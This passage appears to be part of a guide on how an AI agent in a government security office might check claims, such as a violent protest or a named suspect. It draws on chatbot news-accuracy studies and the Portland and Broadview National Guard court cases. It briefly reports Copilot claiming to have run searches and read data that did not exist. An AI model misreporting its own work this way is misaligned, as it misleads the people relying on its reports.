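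Steele's claims also reached the FBI by other routes. Members of Congress sent letters in August 2016 describing information that was in his reports, and a journalist, a senator and a Justice Department lawyer handed over reports that winter. In October Steele forwarded a report that had come from a Turkish businessman through two other people. He noted that it came from a different network of sources and that parts of it were "remarkably similar" to his own work. The similarity is good evidence for his claims only if the second network hadn't already heard them. In July Steele had warned his FBI handler that information from two of his reports might already be circulating in Washington.

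Kathleen Kavalec, a State Department official, found an error in Steele's claims without using any secret information. Steele told her in October that a Russian hacking operation was paying people through the Russian consulate in Miami, but Russia had no consulate there. The investigators learned of the error and of Kavalec's meeting notes in November, but they never interviewed her or asked for the notes. They did interview Steele's main source, and they told the court this was an effort to "further corroborate" Steele's reporting but left out that the source had contradicted it.

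### When silence is evidence

Sometimes the agent searches and finds nothing. What this means depends on how likely it was to find something if the claim were true.

Suppose stone-throwing in the central square would leave a public trace, such as a bystander's video, 80% of the time. If people are throwing stones, the chance of finding nothing is 20%. If they aren't, it is close to 100%, though someone might still post a false rumour. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is the first chance divided by the second, so it is at least 0.2. If false rumours appear on 10% of peaceful evenings, the ratio is 20% divided by 90%, or about 0.22. An agent that finds nothing should then lower its estimate of the chance of stone-throwing from, say, 60% to 25%.

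People who plan attacks try not to leave public traces. If a real plan would leave one only 5% of the time, finding none has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95. It would lower a 5% estimate that R.M. is planning an attack only to 4.8%.

The chances in this table are invented, but they show how much time, distance and secrecy matter.

| Claim | Chance of finding a trace if it is true | Lowest likelihood ratio of silence |
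|---|---|---|
| Stones in the central square, two hours ago | 80% | 0.20 |
| Stones in the central square, ten minutes ago | 30% | 0.70 |
| Stones in a remote village, two hours ago | 20% | 0.80 |
| Stones in the central square during an internet shutdown | 5% | 0.95 |
| A secret attack plan | 5% | 0.95 |
| Any event after the model's training ended, checked from memory | 0% | 1.00 |

For a recent event, the agent should search again later. The middle column has to allow for bad searches as well as missing traces. If 80% of such events leave a video but the agent's search tool finds only half of the videos, the chance of finding one is 40% and the ratio rises to 0.6. Local events are especially easy to miss. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that chatbots answered 79% of questions about BBC Hindi news correctly, compared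 with 89% to 91% for five other BBC services. The failures often involved village incidents or local administration, and the search often returned English pages with different details.

Several sources can also be silent for the same reason. If five newspapers all rely on one news agency, and the agency has nobody at the square, their silence counts as one piece of evidence. Counting it five times would mean multiplying five factors of 0.2 to get 0.0003, which would make the agent almost certain that nothing had happened.

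Evidence the office leaves out can be more informative than a lack of public reports. If police in the square wear cameras and the office has sent only a photograph of a car, the agent should ask for the footage. An honest office could probably supply some within minutes.

### "That didn't happen"

The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reported Maduro's capture on the day it happened, 3 January 2026. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that, a little before 9 am in New York that day, Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search product Perplexity about the capture, using the free default versions of the first three. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that the reports came from misinformation.

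Claude also replied at first that the capture hadn't happened as of January 2025, when its training data ended. It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events, according to a repost of Wired's article, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. Gemini also answered correctly.

ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024 and could not have included the capture, so the event's absence from that data was no evidence either way. ChatGPT treated the absence as proof that the capture hadn't happened. When the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) concludes that the fault lay in deciding when to search. The retest is weaker evidence than it seems, because the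 AI critic Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, had found the problem gone within hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. Still, Claude's answer shows that a search was enough to answer the question correctly.

Perplexity said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it less computing power. The system therefore checked the claim less thoroughly because it was surprising. If the agent did this with an urgent request, it could dismiss a real attack that began an hour ago.

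### Photographs in the wrong place

On 9 June 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California posted two photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. The San Francisco Chronicle had published them that day. When a user asked ChatGPT about them, it placed the troops at Kabul airport in August 2021. It gave the title of the photo set, the date of the picture and the name of a US military image archive. Grok, the chatbot on X, also linked the pictures to Afghanistan, and other users accused Newsom of lying.

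Tuquero (2025), in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, reported that PolitiFact searched the archive for those dates and found neither photograph. Reverse image searches found no copy from before 9 June. The lack of earlier copies was evidence against a 2021 date, because official pictures released that year would have had almost four years to spread online.

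ChatGPT and Grok agreed, but this was not independent confirmation, because AI models learn from much of the same material and can make the same mistakes. In the BBC test, chatbots from all four companies often replaced details in Hindi articles with similar wrong ones. If the agent asks a second model, it should request a record that the agent can open, and should not count the model's opinion as a new source.

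In 2025 the Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked them whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of the 280 answers correctly gave the location, date and photographer, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. GPT-5 did best, but got all three right only a little over a quarter of the time. Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for the description instead of matching the image. Grok said a photograph of a flood in Valencia was taken in Venice, because someone in it wore a "Venice Beach" shirt. Copilot claimed to have run a series of searches and to have read data that the file did not contain.

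Every model also labelled at least one real photograph as AI-generated. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza because its search hadn't found the picture in the press, where such a striking scene "would likely appear". But the press had already published the photograph. The argument is good if the search works, so the agent could first test its search tool on a few published pictures.

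The British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran a longer trial in 2026. From February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing an article on it, and again afterwards. In five months they identified 39 major errors. Two Gemini models wrongly gave Belfast as the location of a video of people throwing objects at police vehicles, and one described a religious procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton. Several models that had made errors answered correctly once Full Fact's article was online.

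Full Fact listed the errors but not how many questions it had asked, so the trial doesn't give an error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface and had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves. An agent inside a government office may well use an old model through a developer interface, so these objections are not entirely reassuring.

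### What has improved

AI models with search have become much better at finding recent news. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots over two weeks on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting. Four scored above 90%, and Gemini 3 Flash led with 95.6%. In 2022, the best systems scored about 60% on a roughly comparable test. Scores fell by about 16 percentage points when the chatbots in the 2026 test answered without a list of options. However, the companies have since released stronger models.

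In over 70% of the errors, the chatbot had found either nothing useful or a different source with different details. It misread the correct source in only 3% of them.

Four models that normally scored between 88% and 96% scored between 19% and 70% when the question contained a false premise. One such question stated that all nine people missing after an avalanche were dead and asked who the six survivors were. The tempting answer was a BBC description of the dead. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but chose the right answer only 46% of the time.

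The office is asking for an order to clear a violent protest, which presupposes that the protest is violent. Before drafting anything, the agent should ask whether it is, and search for "central square tonight" as well as "central square riot".

X users have also rated AI-written fact checks as more helpful than human-written ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had an AI system write 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026 on X posts that users had flagged as misleading. Among politically moderate raters, the AI notes' helpfulness ratings were about ten percentage points higher than those of notes people had written on the same posts. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. These ratings measure whether readers find a note helpful, which is different from whether it is true.

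Even professional fact-checkers often disagree about what is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a comparison on 188 posts in which fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, and Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time.

Benchmarks can make models look better than they are if the answers are already online. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, found that models did worse on claims published after their training data ended. Their benchmark has 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations, with new claims added every quarter. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes another benchmark, which excludes two fact-checking sites from the evidence so that models are less able to copy a verdict. The agent's task is the harder kind, because no fact-checker has written about tonight's protest.

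A model checking a request also has to decide which claims to check and where to look. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models on fact-checking from start to finish and found that a model's accuracy on claims it was given could differ greatly from its performance on the whole process.

### When the requester controls the sources

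The agent can make these comparisons only if the office lets it look for sources, and the simplest way for the office to prevent that is to turn off search. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off search in a test on US and Canadian news, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. An agent without search should say that it couldn't check the claim and ask for someone outside the office who can.

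A government can also keep evidence off the internet. According to New York Times reporting reproduced in the forum thread *US strikes Venezuela / Captures Maduro*, at least one victim of a US attack had family in the Venezuelan town of San Juan de Unare. Security officials cut off the electricity there and made clear that people should not speak publicly about the attack, and posts about it disappeared. An online search that evening might have found nothing about the deaths.

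If the office shuts down the internet around the square, a lack of reports from the square is almost worthless as evidence of calm. The shutdown doesn't prove that the office is lying, because an honest government might do it to stop rioters coordinating. But the office has removed evidence that could contradict its claim, so the agent can reasonably ask for a substitute, such as a visit by a judge or a reporter.

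The office could instead supply the only database. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Web search helped only moderately, but giving the models PolitiFact's own summaries more than tripled their average score on a measure that weights each type of verdict equally. This is encouraging if a careful organisation writes the summaries. The study did not test false summaries, but a model that depends so heavily on the material it receives would probably follow them too.

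The agent can test the database by looking up a fact that it already knows and that the office would rather hide, such as a court ruling against the office. If the ruling is missing, someone may have filtered the records. If it is there, the agent has learned less, because a dishonest office could copy a real database and add one false entry about R.M.

Planted reports are harder to spot. In Full Fact's trial, a Gemini model produced the claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, with links to fake news articles as evidence. Even without a fake article, the office could brief a reporter in the morning and attach the resulting story to its request in the afternoon. The agent should look for a named witness behind each report, and for records made before the office had any reason to invent them, such as a six-year-old registration for R.M.'s swimming pool business.

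### What a check costs

Checking takes time, and during a real attack people can die because of a delay. The agent can weigh that harm against the chance that a check would change its decision. Suppose it is asked to clear a square and thinks there is a 40% chance that the crowd is peaceful. If ten minutes of watching live video would reveal a peaceful crowd three times out of four, there is a 30% chance that watching would stop the agent from wrongly clearing the square. If wrongly clearing it would cause 10 units of harm, the check prevents 3 units on average. There is also a 60% chance that the crowd is violent, so if ten more minutes of stone-throwing would cause 1 unit of harm, the delay causes 0.6 units on average. With these probabilities, the check is worth making unless ten more minutes of violence would do at least half as much harm as wrongly clearing the square.

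A check that can't change the decision, such as finding a fifth photograph of the burned car, isn't worth making even if it takes little effort. The agent can also reduce the delay by drafting the order while the video plays.

In R.M.'s case, exposure may be a bigger problem than delay. If the agent phones the chemical seller and asks about R.M., the seller might warn R.M., which could ruin a genuine investigation, or tell the neighbours that R.M. is a terrorist, which could ruin an innocent person's life. Even a web search gives R.M.'s name to the search company.

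Some checks reveal less information. The agent could download the whole business register and look up R.M. in its own copy. It could ask the seller what pool companies usually buy, without naming anyone. For the informant's report, it could ask a judge or an inspector with security clearance to read the original and confirm what the informant said.

An office that wants to avoid scrutiny can call everything secret. Secrecy is a plausible reason to withhold the informant's name, but not to stop the agent from checking claims about a square that thousands of people can see. If the office refuses to allow outside checks and also refuses to let someone with clearance read the evidence, the agent should record both refusals.

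## When the claim is that a protest is violent

Thousands of people can see what happens in a public square, so the office's claim about the protest ought to be easier to check than its claim about R.M., but checking it can still take weeks. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered soldiers to guard two immigration buildings, in Portland, Oregon, and in Broadview, near Chicago, saying that violent protesters were attacking the buildings. The claimed 1,000% rise in assaults on ICE officers across the country couldn't show what was happening at either one. The states and cities sued, and the lawsuits made public police logs, internal emails and staffing records that officials rarely release.

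The soldiers belonged to the National Guard, a part-time force that a state's governor normally commands. A federal statute lets the president take command of it during an invasion or a rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The court cases were mostly about this last condition. To meet it, protesters had to be seriously hindering federal officers in their work, so some violence was not enough.

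### Portland in June and September

Protests began outside Portland's ICE building in June 2025, after federal officers arrested asylum seekers at the city's immigration court. The crowds were usually smaller than 100, but some protesters were dangerous. On 14 June protesters threw rocks and fireworks at officers, chained the outer doors with officers inside and broke the glass of the front door. On 24 June officers arrested someone for attacking an officer with a machete and a knife. City police made 25 arrests between 11 and 19 June. Because of the damage, DHS closed the building from 13 June to 7 July, and most of the ICE officers worked from temporary offices.

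Trump announced the deployment on 27 September in a post that called Portland "War ravaged", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called up 200 Oregon Guard members the next day. Federal judge Immergut (2025) blocked the call-up on 4 October in *Opinion and Order Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*. She accepted that the protests had been violent in June but found that officers had since brought them under control. City police had reported about 20 protesters or fewer each day from 22 to 26 September. On the 26th they saw 8 to 15 people, mostly "sitting in lawn chairs".

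The government appealed. On 20 October 2025, in *State of Oregon v. Trump*, two of three Ninth Circuit judges reviewed the same police reports, along with statements from federal officials, and found more evidence of trouble than the lower court had.

| September 2025 | Protesters | Worst reported incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40 to 200 | Federal officers used gas to clear a path for vehicles |
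| 6th | 50 to 60 | Officers pushed people back so that vehicles could enter |
| 9th | 7 to 30 | A group of protesters assaulted a woman outside the building |
| 18th | About 150, later 50 to 60 | People threw objects at a city police car |
| 19th | 50 | Someone attacked a journalist, and officers fired munitions to break up the crowd |
| 22nd to 26th | 20 or fewer | People shone flashlights into drivers' eyes |
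| 27th | 50 to 60 | People blocked the driveway before a shift change |

The two courts sometimes described the same evening differently. Immergut wrote that on 18 September there were no issues with federal property or personnel. The appeals judges wrote that protesters had screamed and thrown objects at a police car. Both were summarising the same police email, and both summaries can be true, because the car belonged to the city. An AI that read only one of the rulings would be misled, so it should read the email itself.

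### Which weeks count

Immergut looked mainly at the days and weeks before the order. The appeals panel thought this was a mistake, because the statute doesn't limit which facts a president may consider. It also complained, with some justification, that she had never defined how far back she was looking. The third judge, Susan Graber, dissented. She pointed out that the statute is in the present tense, and argued that earlier unrest doesn't satisfy it once that unrest has died down.

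An AI can use both the June evidence of what the protest could turn into and the September evidence of whether it was still like that. Between 11 and 29 June, federal officials described serious incidents on four days out of 19, or about one day in five. Graber found no incident of protesters disrupting federal work in the two weeks before Trump's post. If the June rate had still applied, the chance of 14 days in a row without an incident would have been 0.8 to the power of 14, or about 4%, so those two weeks are fairly strong evidence that the protest had changed.

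But the answer depends heavily on how one classifies the evening of 19 September. If that disturbance counts as a serious incident, there was one in 14 days, and the chance of one or none at the June rate is about 20%. The calculation also treats each day as independent, but violent days tend to cluster, which makes long quiet spells more common than the calculation implies.

The panel also argued that the calm depended on extra federal officers who couldn't stay forever. This is plausible, so quiet days alone don't prove the officers were unnecessary. An AI could look at what happened when some of them left. By 1 September the Federal Protective Service (FPS), which guards federal buildings, had sent ten tactical officers from Portland to other parts of the country. An FPS supervisor told city police that night that he was "not concerned" about the protesters. This is one supervisor's view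 on one night, and officers did have to use gas later, but he had no obvious reason to play down the danger to his own staff.

An AI should also end the window when the official makes the decision, because otherwise the reaction to a measure becomes evidence for it. Trump posted his announcement at 7:19 am Eastern (4:19 am in Portland) on 27 September. The panel counted that day's blocked driveway among the events before the call-up, since Hegseth didn't sign the formal order until the 28th. But the crowd probably gathered after the post, and perhaps because of it. By the 28th there were up to 200 people outside the building.

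### What the police logs could miss

The city was suing the government, so its police were not neutral. Their logs are still better evidence than anything they could have written for the lawsuit, because officers wrote most of them before it was filed. Both sides also quoted from them.

The bigger worry is that the police weren't looking. On 5 September, for example, an officer drove past twice and saw one person the first time and eight the second. His report would not have included a fight at 11 pm unless someone had told him. In June, the police chief had spoken publicly about avoiding any appearance of support for immigration agents. FPS said that the police would respond only when someone's life or safety was at risk, and that on 9 September they didn't come even though protesters were assaulting the woman. Graber read the record differently and thought the police had otherwise helped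 fully. But police who keep their distance for any reason will record less violence.

Injury records are a useful cross-check, since an officer who needs treatment usually reports it. *Federal judge permanently blocks Trump from deploying National Guard to Portland* (Wilson and Wiley, 2025) gives the figures that Judge Immergut used in her final ruling. The Federal Protective Service counted 21 injuries over the summer, with 11 in June, four in July and six in August, and none in September.

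The August figure is surprising because in October Graber had described only one incident that month, in which officers used pepper spray to get a vehicle past protesters. Either more happened in August than the first round of evidence showed, or several officers were hurt in that incident or for reasons that had little to do with protesters. The totals don't show which, but they do support her main point, because the September figure is zero.

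### The 115 officers

The government also argued that guarding the building was wearing out FPS. The main evidence was a number that passed through several hands.

On 30 September Robert Cantu, a regional deputy director of FPS, asked a member of staff how many FPS personnel had deployed to Portland and was told 115. On 2 October he swore that "115 FPS officers have had to deploy". At the appeals court's hearing on 9 October a judge asked whether all 115 were still there, and the lawyer replied that some had gone home but many remained.

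The panel accepted the figure of 115 and divided it by the agency's 497 inspectors, the officers who mainly patrol federal buildings, to get 23.1%. It held that the president could reasonably rely on this and called the evidence undisputed. In a brief filed after the ruling, the government's lawyers also called it undisputed that nearly a quarter of the agency's capacity had gone to one medium-sized city. Immergut had used the number too, but concluded from it that civilian officers had been able to cope. Nobody disputed the figure because only the government had the records needed to do so.

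Graber noticed from the wording alone that the declaration gave a total for four months and didn't say how many officers were in Portland at once. For all the court knew, she wrote, FPS had sent a different group of eight officers each week. The majority replied that this couldn't be right, because city police had counted 26 FPS officers on duty on 6 September. Graber answered that some of those might have been local.

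Two days after the ruling, the government had to hand over evidence for the trial that showed how many of the redeployed officers were in Portland at any one time. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Letter Under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 28(j)* (2025) lists 27 from mid-June, 31 from mid-July, 29 from mid-August and 20 from 10 September. (The state's lawyers corrected what looked like a typing error in the dates of the middle two periods.) Graber's figure of eight was too low, but much closer than 115. The letter's four counts add up to 107, so the original total seems to have come mostly from adding successive rotations together.

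On 27 October the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) told the court that the figure of 115 referred to deployments and that some officers had deployed more than once. About 86 people had deployed, 65 of them inspectors. The department withdrew the claim about nearly a quarter of the agency and apologised.

| What the number counts | Number | Share of the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments up to 30 September | 115 | 23.1% of inspectors, as the panel calculated it |
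| Individual officers | 86 | 11.1% of all 776 law enforcement officers |
| Individual inspectors | 65 | 13.1% of 497 inspectors |
| Most officers there at one time | 31 | 4.0% of all officers |
| Officers there when Trump gave the order | 20 | 2.6% of all officers |

This could have happened without anyone lying. A member of staff counted trips, Cantu wrote "officers", the judges compared the result with inspectors, and the lawyers wrote about the agency's entire "capacity". Each step made the strain look worse, much as "angry" became "planning" in the memo about R.M. Authenticating the declaration would not have helped, because it did come from Cantu and he made it under oath.

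The government argued that the correction changed little. Its lawyers said they had never claimed that all the officers were there at once, and that nothing showed the panel had relied on any such ambiguity. This is only partly convincing. The panel might well have ruled the same way with the right number, because it also relied on the violence in June and the closure of the building. But it did use the wrong number, including in a calculation of its own.

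*Amended Declaration of Robert Cantu* (Cantu, 2025) gave the lower figures under oath but still held that FPS couldn't sustain the deployment. That may be true, since twenty exhausted officers could be a real problem for an agency that normally assigned four to the building. Cantu had earlier said that 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, had become the norm, and that FPS had spent over $2 million on overtime and expenses. But he didn't say how many people worked those hours, or for how long, which a duty roster would have shown. Neither the corrected declaration nor the lawyers' letter of 27 October gave the most important figure, the number present at one time.

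Graber thought a court shouldn't resolve a vague statement in favour of the only party able to make it clear. The same rule would suit an AI agent. If the security office says that 115 officers "have had to deploy" to the square, the agent should ask how many are there now and whether anyone was counted twice.

### What a court decides when it defers

The panel asked whether the president's view was a plausible reading of the facts "within a range of honest judgment", a test from an earlier case about troops in Los Angeles. It did not rule that Portland was violent enough to need soldiers. Under this test, a president can't act in bad faith or without any evidence, but judges can rule for the government even if they think the president is probably wrong. The panel allowed that Trump might have exaggerated on social media, as long as other facts supported the decision.

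There are good reasons for such a test. Congress gave this decision to the president, and whether the president's forces can cope is partly a matter of judgment. Officials may also have to act before a court can hold a trial. Ryan Nelson, a judge in the majority, would have gone further and held that courts can't review the decision at all. He added that sending 200 troops for 60 days was a modest response that suggested good faith.

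None of this makes the claim more likely to be true. An AI that found the ruling on 21 October should have concluded that two judges thought an honest president could see Portland this way, not that the crowd outside the building was violent.

An AI has reason to defer to officials too, because it usually knows less than they do and because an AI that overruled elected governments whenever it doubted them would be dangerous. But if the AI defers because a court will look at the facts later, and the court then defers to the official, nobody has checked the facts. The AI can leave the decision to whoever has the authority and still report that its own checks don't support the claim. It also doesn't have to draft an order that asserts the claim as fact.

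On 24 October the Ninth Circuit suspended the panel's ruling while the court's judges voted on whether to rehear the case. On 28 October they voted to rehear it en banc, before a larger group of judges, and set the ruling aside. Immergut held a three-day trial and permanently blocked the deployment on 7 November. She wrote that since June there had been only isolated, fairly minor violence, largely between protesters and counter-protesters, and that the president had no lawful basis for the call-up even when given great deference. The White House said it expected a higher court to vindicate it, and the government appealed a week later.

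### Broadview

Broadview, a village of about 8,000 people twelve miles west of central Chicago, has a building where ICE briefly holds detainees before moving them elsewhere. Protests there grew in September 2025, after 250 to 300 extra federal agents began arriving in Illinois for an immigration campaign. *State of Illinois v. Trump* (Perry, 2025), the ruling that first blocked the Illinois deployment, reports that local police usually saw fewer than 50 protesters and never more than 200. The building stayed open throughout. ICE did report crimes, including slashed tyres on 15 vehicles.

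On 26 September DHS asked the Pentagon for about 100 troops, claiming that federal buildings in Illinois had come under "coordinated assault by violent groups" aligned with terrorist organisations. It made the same claim about Oregon in a memo that day, in almost the same words. Offices reuse wording to save time, so the repetition doesn't show that the claim was false. But Portland's building had closed for more than three weeks and Broadview's had never closed, so a description used for both gives little information about either. An AI that had only the text of both memos could have noticed the repeated wording. Perry found no evidence that a common group was behind the separate acts of violence in Illinois, and Graber found no sign of organisation in Portland.

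The government supported its case with sworn declarations from an ICE field office director and a Border Patrol chief, who described much more violence than the local police did. Perry found the two accounts of the protests outside the building impossible to reconcile, and gave several reasons for not relying on the federal officials.

Her best reason was that both men cited the arrests on 27 September of people said to have carried weapons and assaulted agents, but neither mentioned that grand juries had refused to indict at least three of them. Grand juries are panels of citizens who decide whether a federal prosecution can go ahead. A refusal doesn't prove that nothing happened, but prosecutors present these cases without a defence lawyer in the room and seldom fail to get an indictment. At least one of the refusals was in the court records by 7 October, so an AI with web access could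 have looked up the defendants by name before relying on the declarations.

Perry also thought the officials tended to treat protest as riot. One official's complaints included the use of bullhorns at a rally. In court, the government's lawyer argued that protesters in gas masks wanted to hurt officers, although most of the photographs showed Covid masks. Federal agents had warned Broadview police on 26 or 27 September to expect "a shitshow", and Perry reasoned that officers who expect one are more likely to experience one. This is a fair reason for caution, but it applies to nearly every witness, including the local police, who worked for governments that opposed the deployment.

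Emails that DHS hadn't written for the court helped resolve the conflict between the two accounts. On 4 October, the day Trump authorised the call-up, about 30 people protested at Broadview. Local officers arrived within ten minutes and moved them back without DHS having to step in. In emails to the state police that weekend, DHS called the situation "great" and thanked them. Perry noted that these emails fitted the state's account better than they fitted DHS's own declarations.

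A third declarant had sworn that FPS had asked for Guard members to protect the federal courthouse in Chicago on 10 October. This was wrong, and the government corrected it. Perry accepted that people working in a hurry make mistakes, but concluded that all three declarations from people with first-hand knowledge contained unreliable information. The courthouse error is the weakest of her reasons for doubting the claims about Broadview, because it concerned a different building and the declarant swore that it wasn't deliberate.

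Police also described in detail how trouble began on 12 September. That morning, 80 to 100 people were singing and chanting. Around 10 am, 20 to 30 masked agents in camouflage parked across the street and walked towards the building. The crowd grew louder and pressed closer. Police stood between the two groups, and people calmed down once the agents were inside. Later, after some people had stood in the driveway, ICE ordered everyone to leave, then fired tear gas 20 to 30 minutes after the order. An official who wrote only that "agents used gas on a crowd that surged towards the building" would have described real events but badly misled readers about how they were connected.

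### What the Supreme Court left open

The Illinois case reached the Supreme Court, which on 23 December 2025 refused to let the deployment go ahead while the lawsuit continued. The Court concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military, not federal police. On that reading, the government first had to identify a law that allowed the military to enforce the laws in Illinois, and it had not done so. The justices therefore didn't need to decide how violent Broadview was. The long argument about how many FPS officers were in Portland may also have been legally irrelevant.

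On 31 December Trump announced that the Guard would leave Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, and the troops went home in January 2026. An AI would be making the same kind of mistake if it cited the Supreme Court's order as proof that the protests were peaceful or the October panel's ruling as proof that they were violent.

### Six checks, and how soon they work

Much of the dispute in the courts was about six questions. The last column of the table is a judgment about what an AI could have learned on the day of the order.

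| Question | Portland | Broadview | On the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the violence? | Mostly June, with scattered incidents in September | Reported from June onwards, but the scene was under control on 4 October | News reports and dated video |
| How big was the crowd? | 20 or fewer on the five days before the order | Usually under 50, never over 200 | Live video, or a call to local police |
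| What share took part? | 25 arrests in nine days in June, from crowds usually under 100 | On 3 October, about 17 arrests or detentions among 200 people | A rough guess from video and arrest reports |
| Who was hurt? | FPS injuries fell from 11 in June to none in September | Federal officials described assaults on agents | Ambulance calls; agency totals only from inside |
| Who started it? | Later violence was largely between protesters and counter-protesters | On 12 September, the mood changed when agents arrived | Continuous footage, if its owner will share it |
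| Do local police agree? | No, but they often kept their distance | No, and DHS's emails supported them | A phone call |

Outsiders could get the FPS rosters, the injury totals and the DHS emails only through the lawsuits. An AI working inside DHS might have found all of them in an afternoon if the department had given it access. The city police reports also became public as court exhibits, but anyone with a plausible reason could have phoned the precinct on 26 September and asked how many people were outside the building.

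The share of protesters who were violent is the hardest to measure, because arrests can overstate or understate it. Police miss people who throw something and run, and they arrest others for standing in a road. Local police arrested roughly five people at Broadview on 3 October, and two of them faced battery charges. Video is better, but it should show the whole crowd, since footage of only a fight can make everyone look violent.

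To establish who started a clash, a checker needs a recording that begins before it. Local and state police had kept cameras running continuously around the Broadview building since 13 September, the day after the masked agents arrived. Requesting the footage from the hour before each clash would have been more useful than gathering statements about who was to blame.

Suppose the agent runs these checks on the central square at 22:00. Live video shows about 3,000 people. Most are standing and singing, but around 30 near the police line are throwing stones. The fire service confirms the burned car, and the ambulance service has treated two officers. The city's police commander says the stone-throwing started after a line of officers pushed into the crowd at 21:05. The agent should tell the office that it was right about the violence, but that about 1% of the crowd is taking part. It could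 offer to draft an order that closes the street beside the police line, and ask why arresting 30 people would require clearing everyone else from the square.

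## When the claim is that a named person is a threat

The agent can watch the square on live video but has no way to observe R.M.'s planning. Suppose it asks the security office for more information, and the office replies: "R.M. belongs to the Northern Brigade, a banned group, and has bought chemicals. R.M. will attack within days."

The reply makes claims about R.M.'s past conduct, membership in the Brigade and future conduct. It also assumes that the person in the office's files is the person the office wants to detain. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, R.M. could belong to the Brigade but only hand out leaflets for it.

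| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Who might hold some of it outside the office |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: this is the right R.M. | Exact date of birth, ID number, fingerprints | Civil registry, passport office |
| Past conduct: R.M. bought chemicals | Receipts, bank records, witnesses | The seller, the bank |
| Membership: R.M. belongs to the Brigade | A conviction, messages to known members, an admission | Courts, phone companies, former members |
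| Prediction: R.M. will attack | A target, a date, a weapon, a rehearsal | Often nobody, unless R.M. told a friend or relative |

### The right name and the wrong person

Suppose one in 20,000 of the country's 10 million adults has R.M.'s name. That is 500 people. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, about eight were born in any given year, so an analyst who accepts "a similar date of birth" may be choosing among several people. But the chance that anyone else with the name was born on the same day is only about 2%, so the agent should insist on the full date or an ID number.

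Even a fingerprint match can be wrong. After bombs killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, the FBI searched its database for a print found on a bag of detonators and matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners agreed on the match. In April the Spanish police told the FBI that the print did not match his, but the FBI arrested him in May. He spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

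A search through millions of prints tends to find the one most like the culprit's, so a close match means less than it would for someone the police already suspected for other reasons. The later FBI examiners also knew what the first had concluded. Only the Spanish police had reached their own view, and they were right. The agent should ask how the office found R.M. and, if it was through a database search, look for a second identifier.

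### Eight points for membership

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, against Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Officers decided who belonged to the gang by filling in a form called the Alien Enemy Validation Guide. Attorney General Bondi attached the form to a memo of 14 March, *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). The form applied to Venezuelan citizens aged 14 or over who were not permanent residents of the United States. Officers gave points for 20 kinds of evidence, and the table shows most of them.

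| Points | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | A conviction for gang activity; an admission to an officer; phone calls with known members about the gang's business |
| 6 | Crimes committed with members; written communications with known members; possession of the gang's rules |
| 5 | Court records that identify the person as a member |
| 4 | Police or intelligence reports that do so; tattoos "denoting membership/loyalty"; insignia or clothing known to show allegiance |
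| 3 | Credible statements from victims, informants or members of the community; payments to or from known members |
| 2 | Living with known members; a group photo with two or more of them; gang hand signs, graffiti or social media posts |

An officer normally validated someone as a member at eight points or more. At six or seven, the officer had to consult a supervisor and ICE's lawyers before deciding. At five or fewer, the officer was not supposed to validate the person "at this time", but a footnote added that a low score did not amount to a finding that the person was not an enemy.

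A tattoo and a piece of clothing could therefore add up to eight points without any crime. Because all of those points came from symbols or associations, the officer had to consult a supervisor and the lawyers first. This safeguard didn't apply to someone with a tattoo and a police report, which also add up to eight points. The Guide didn't instruct officers to check whether the report was itself based on the tattoo, so one tattoo could count twice.

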